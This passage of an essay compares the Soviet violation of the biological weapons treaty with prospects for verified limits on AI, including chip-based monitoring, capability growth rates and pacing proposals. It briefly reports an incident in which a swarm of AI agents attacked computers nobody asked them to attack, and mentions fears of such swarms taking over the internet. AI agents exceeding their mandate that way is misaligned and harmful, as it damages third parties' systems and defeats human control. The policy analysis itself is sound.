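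### Two readings of the same history

The case shows that a major power can sign an unverified ban in bad faith and keep the secret for many years. On one reading, it also shows that a rival will cheat on such a ban, but one government's behavior cannot establish a general rule.

On the other reading, the case shows that restraint can be safe even when a rival cheats. Both readings can be true, since the first is about what the rival will do and the second is about how much it matters. The first carries over to AI easily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead (quoted in Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The second carries over only if AI resembles germ weapons in the ways that made American restraint safe.

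### How AI differs from germ weapons

The comparison that follows is not taken from the papers above, although some of its evidence comes from named sources.

Unlike germ weapons, advanced AI is useful every day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software. Goldstein describes an Anthropic model that found over ten thousand software vulnerabilities and cites reports that the company's engineers were helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations.

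The simplest argument for the renunciation, that the United States was better off without biological weapons whatever Moscow did, is weaker for AI, because a country that gave up advanced AI would lose income, scientific research and military capability. It would be better off holding back whatever its rivals did only if building AI quickly were dangerous to the country building it.

The United States could give up biological weapons partly because it had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons would also discourage an open, devastating attack that used AI, but they offer little protection against the theft of secrets or a gradual loss of economic power. If a rival's AI could break into military command systems, as Goldstein fears, nuclear deterrence might weaken.

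The central dispute is how much a rival could gain from a lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Whether American restraint on germ weapons did harm depends on the same question, and for AI nobody has a good answer yet. If a lead of a few months brings only modest advantages, a country can safely hold back for a while, but if it brings lasting control, even a short delay could be disastrous.

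Germ weapons had no commercial market. The Army owned the American program, so Nixon could end nearly all of it with an order. Private companies, by contrast, build most advanced AI, and they compete for customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. AI companies also have at least as many trade secrets to protect from inspectors as the drug companies that resisted the 2001 protocol.

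Private developers have one advantage for verification because their employees can speak in public. In July 2026, more than a thousand of these employees signed a public letter about the dangers of rapid AI progress, which no Biopreparat scientist could have done. Employees of a secret government project, in China or the United States, would lose that freedom.

The inputs to AI are also easier to see than those for biological weapons. A vaccine plant can grow anthrax in its ordinary fermenters, whereas training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity, and cooling equipment. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months. Chips do not multiply as germs do, and according to Goldstein, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who has it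 can copy it.

Secret programs can also hurt the country that runs them, as the Soviet one did. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. A hidden project might be more prone to such accidents because it could not easily invite outside experts to test its models.

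In principle, this gives every government a selfish reason to be careful, but the Soviet precedent is discouraging. After the Sverdlovsk leak, the government falsely blamed contaminated meat and built a bigger anthrax plant. Leaders who can hide an accident may not learn much from it, though an AI accident that spread over the internet would be harder to hide.

### When can governments check?

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory in 2023 about why governments can verify limits on some dual-use technologies and not others. The first factor is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors need to see more when the two look alike. The second is how widely armies and businesses use the technology. If it is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one weapon can learn many unrelated secrets.

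Vaynman and Volpe applied this to 24 technologies. The table gives an example or two of each combination.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s. Satellites could check them. | Warships. Governments relied mainly on their own intelligence. |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear material. Governments accepted intrusive inspections. | Modern biotechnology and cyber weapons. Governments could not agree on adequate checks. |

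They call the bottom right cell a "dead zone" for arms control. The Convention is the only agreement they found there, and they consider it badly flawed because nobody can verify compliance. They expect AI to fall into the same cell, since military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) is somewhat more hopeful about large groups of AI chips. He places them between missile silos and fermenters because they are big physical installations, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency.

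This differs less from Vaynman and Volpe's view than it seems to, because they mainly considered limits on military uses of AI. A treaty could instead limit the computation in any training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then only have to measure how much computation the chips had done, rather than judge what a laboratory intends, as they would have to under the Convention. This would ease the problem of telling military uses from others, but inspectors could still learn secrets.

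Proposals for chip-based verification differ in detail, but a typical system would work roughly like this:

1. Governments declare their large data centers and the advanced chips inside them. Inspectors check the declarations against other records, such as chip sales.
2. A developer announces any training run above an agreed amount of computation before it starts.
3. The chips or the data center keep records that the operator cannot secretly alter. Cryptography could let a chip confirm how much work it has done without giving away the model or the data.
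4. A joint agency compares those records with the announcement and the list of chips. It might also repeat a small part of the training to see whether it gets the same result.
5. If something does not match, the agency asks to visit the site.

A country could try to evade an agreement by building an undeclared data center. American officials raised a similar objection to the Convention's inspection protocol in 2001. But a hidden data center needs chips, and chip makers know how many they have sold. Chips should be easier to trace than the bacterial nutrient that exposed Iraq's germ program, because few companies make the best ones. Smuggling and sales made before an agreement would still leave some chips unaccounted for.

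In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds the nuclear record encouraging because the strongest system for each main type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. Weaker early versions did fail, most notably when inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. He thinks chip-based checks could become about as manageable as nuclear ones if engineers develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. He also recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand quickly.

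Daley warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Software that detects a forbidden training run could also reveal how fast a laboratory is progressing or how much computing power a country could mobilize. A government that fears this will share less, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying and will demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

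Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Better methods let a developer train a stronger model with the same chips, and some models become more capable when they use more computation on each answer, without more training. A limit on computation would therefore need regular revision. AI could help inspectors review the evidence, as the 2025 American proposal for the Convention assumes. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to.

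### What a year of secrecy is worth

Suppose that outsiders have a 5 percent chance of exposing a secret program in any given year. The chance that it stays secret for 17 years, the time between the signing of the Convention and Pasechnik's defection, is

0.95^17 ≈ 0.42,

or about 42 percent. The 5 percent is only an assumption, because one program is not enough to estimate the true rate. But it shows that a government would not need extraordinary luck to keep such a secret for that long.

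The Soviet military got few new weapons out of those years. A secret AI project could gain far more in much less time. METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks they can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length here means how long the work would take a skilled person. Over one year, the increase is

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

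Anthropic's slightly older estimate, a doubling about every four months, implies an eightfold increase in a year. The company reported that one of its models could manage 12-hour tasks in early 2026. A tenfold increase would raise that to 120 hours, or three working weeks.

A hidden project would probably advance more slowly, because it would have fewer chips, could not recruit openly and would earn nothing from customers. At half the usual speed, the length of tasks its models can handle would grow about threefold in a year. The project might also start from behind, since Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If American companies stopped completely, a secret Chinese project would catch up in about seven months at full speed, or 14 at half speed. A model that can handle tasks ten times longer also does not give its owner ten times the military power.

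Even with these allowances, exposure after 17 years would come much too late. To have an even chance of finding a full-speed project before its models' task length doubled, which would take 3.6 months, inspectors would need about a 90 percent chance of exposing it within a year, instead of 5 percent. Defectors alone are unlikely to expose projects that quickly, so an AI agreement would also have to monitor chips while developers are using them. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information, but too late to serve as a warning.

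Governments would also have to respond quickly. About two and a half years passed between Pasechnik's defection and Yeltsin's order to stop the Soviet program. At METR's rate, that is long enough for more than eight doublings. Daley therefore wants governments to settle the penalties in advance, starting with closer inspection and perhaps extending to loss of market access.

### Current proposals

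The United States renounced biological weapons unilaterally, and the Convention was an agreement without verification. Most current proposals for restraint on AI combine some unilateral caution with preparations for an agreement that governments could verify.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from AI company employees, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not call for a pause. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the first signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171 and, according to IFP, a Washington research group, to more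 than 1,300.

The letter's signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They want tools for checking compliance to exist before anyone has to rely on a promise. The Convention's members relied on promises before they had such tools. The signatories avoid the hardest question, which is how much of a slowdown those tools should eventually be used to enforce.

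Amodei's plan goes further. In September he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and called for coordination among democratic countries and then with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, and pace the most advanced AI more generally. The speed limit might mean a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself, according to the technology newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

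For the United States, such a law would be unilateral restraint, because it would not bind Chinese companies. One wait of 60 to 90 days is much shorter than a seven-month lead. Three would total six to nine months, which could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers did not slow down and the American companies made no other progress. The United States could therefore follow the plan at first without losing its lead, but the risk would grow with each new generation of models unless China accepted something similar.

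Amodei rejects a full pause and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to keep American export controls on chips while talking to China. Anthropic also argues for keeping a lead and credits those controls with protecting it. The controls would make a hidden Chinese project slower and smaller. But they also give China a reason to suspect that an agreement on pacing would lock in American superiority, which makes it harder to get the Chinese cooperation that a treaty depends on.

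Embedded evaluators could also ease the kind of doubt Soviet officials had about the American renunciation. These outside experts would have regular access to a company and could report on whether it was really holding back. Chinese officials might not believe evaluators invited by an American company, so the arrangement would be more convincing if it eventually included people they trusted.

Talks between the United States and China on AI have not got as far as verification. In September 2026 the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share research. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no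 details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December article "The AI arms race has a new front".

A hotline is useful when both sides want to stop the same accident from spreading. It would not have helped much over Sverdlovsk, where the Soviet government was lying. IFP recommends that the two governments also use their dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would address the problem of lying more directly.

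*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is at the far end of the range. It would let only members own or run the chips that might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and only under international supervision. Superintelligence does not yet exist, whereas biological weapons already had generals and scientists to defend them when the Convention banned them. But AI also has powerful defenders, in companies and governments, and they can point to real uses for it.

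### The case against both

Some people oppose both unilateral restraint and an international agreement. They argue that unilateral restraint gives ground to China, which will keep developing AI, and that an agreement would do the same more slowly, because China would cheat as the Soviet Union did. Goldstein favors trying for an agreement, but he supplies some evidence for this view. He thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to blunt the American advantage and is unlikely to take part in a pause.

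Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so delaying it by a year could also lead to many deaths. Critics suspect that rules written with the leading companies' help would protect them from competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

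The Soviet precedent supports these critics' case against any AI treaty modeled on the Convention. It supports them less on what the United States should do alone, because there they also have to assume that a country that races ahead will control what it builds. A government gains nothing by building AI first if it expects to lose control of it. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies and economies.

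The critics' case is strong against a long American halt, which could use up the country's lead within months, but much weaker against testing verification now. Daley proposes that chipmakers, laboratories and independent scientists run short trials to find out what a monitoring system can detect, what secrets it reveals and how soon it raises an alarm. Each country could begin trials separately, without slowing its AI development. Scientists spent two decades on similar tests for the ban on nuclear explosions, and Daley thinks AI is moving too fast to take that long again.
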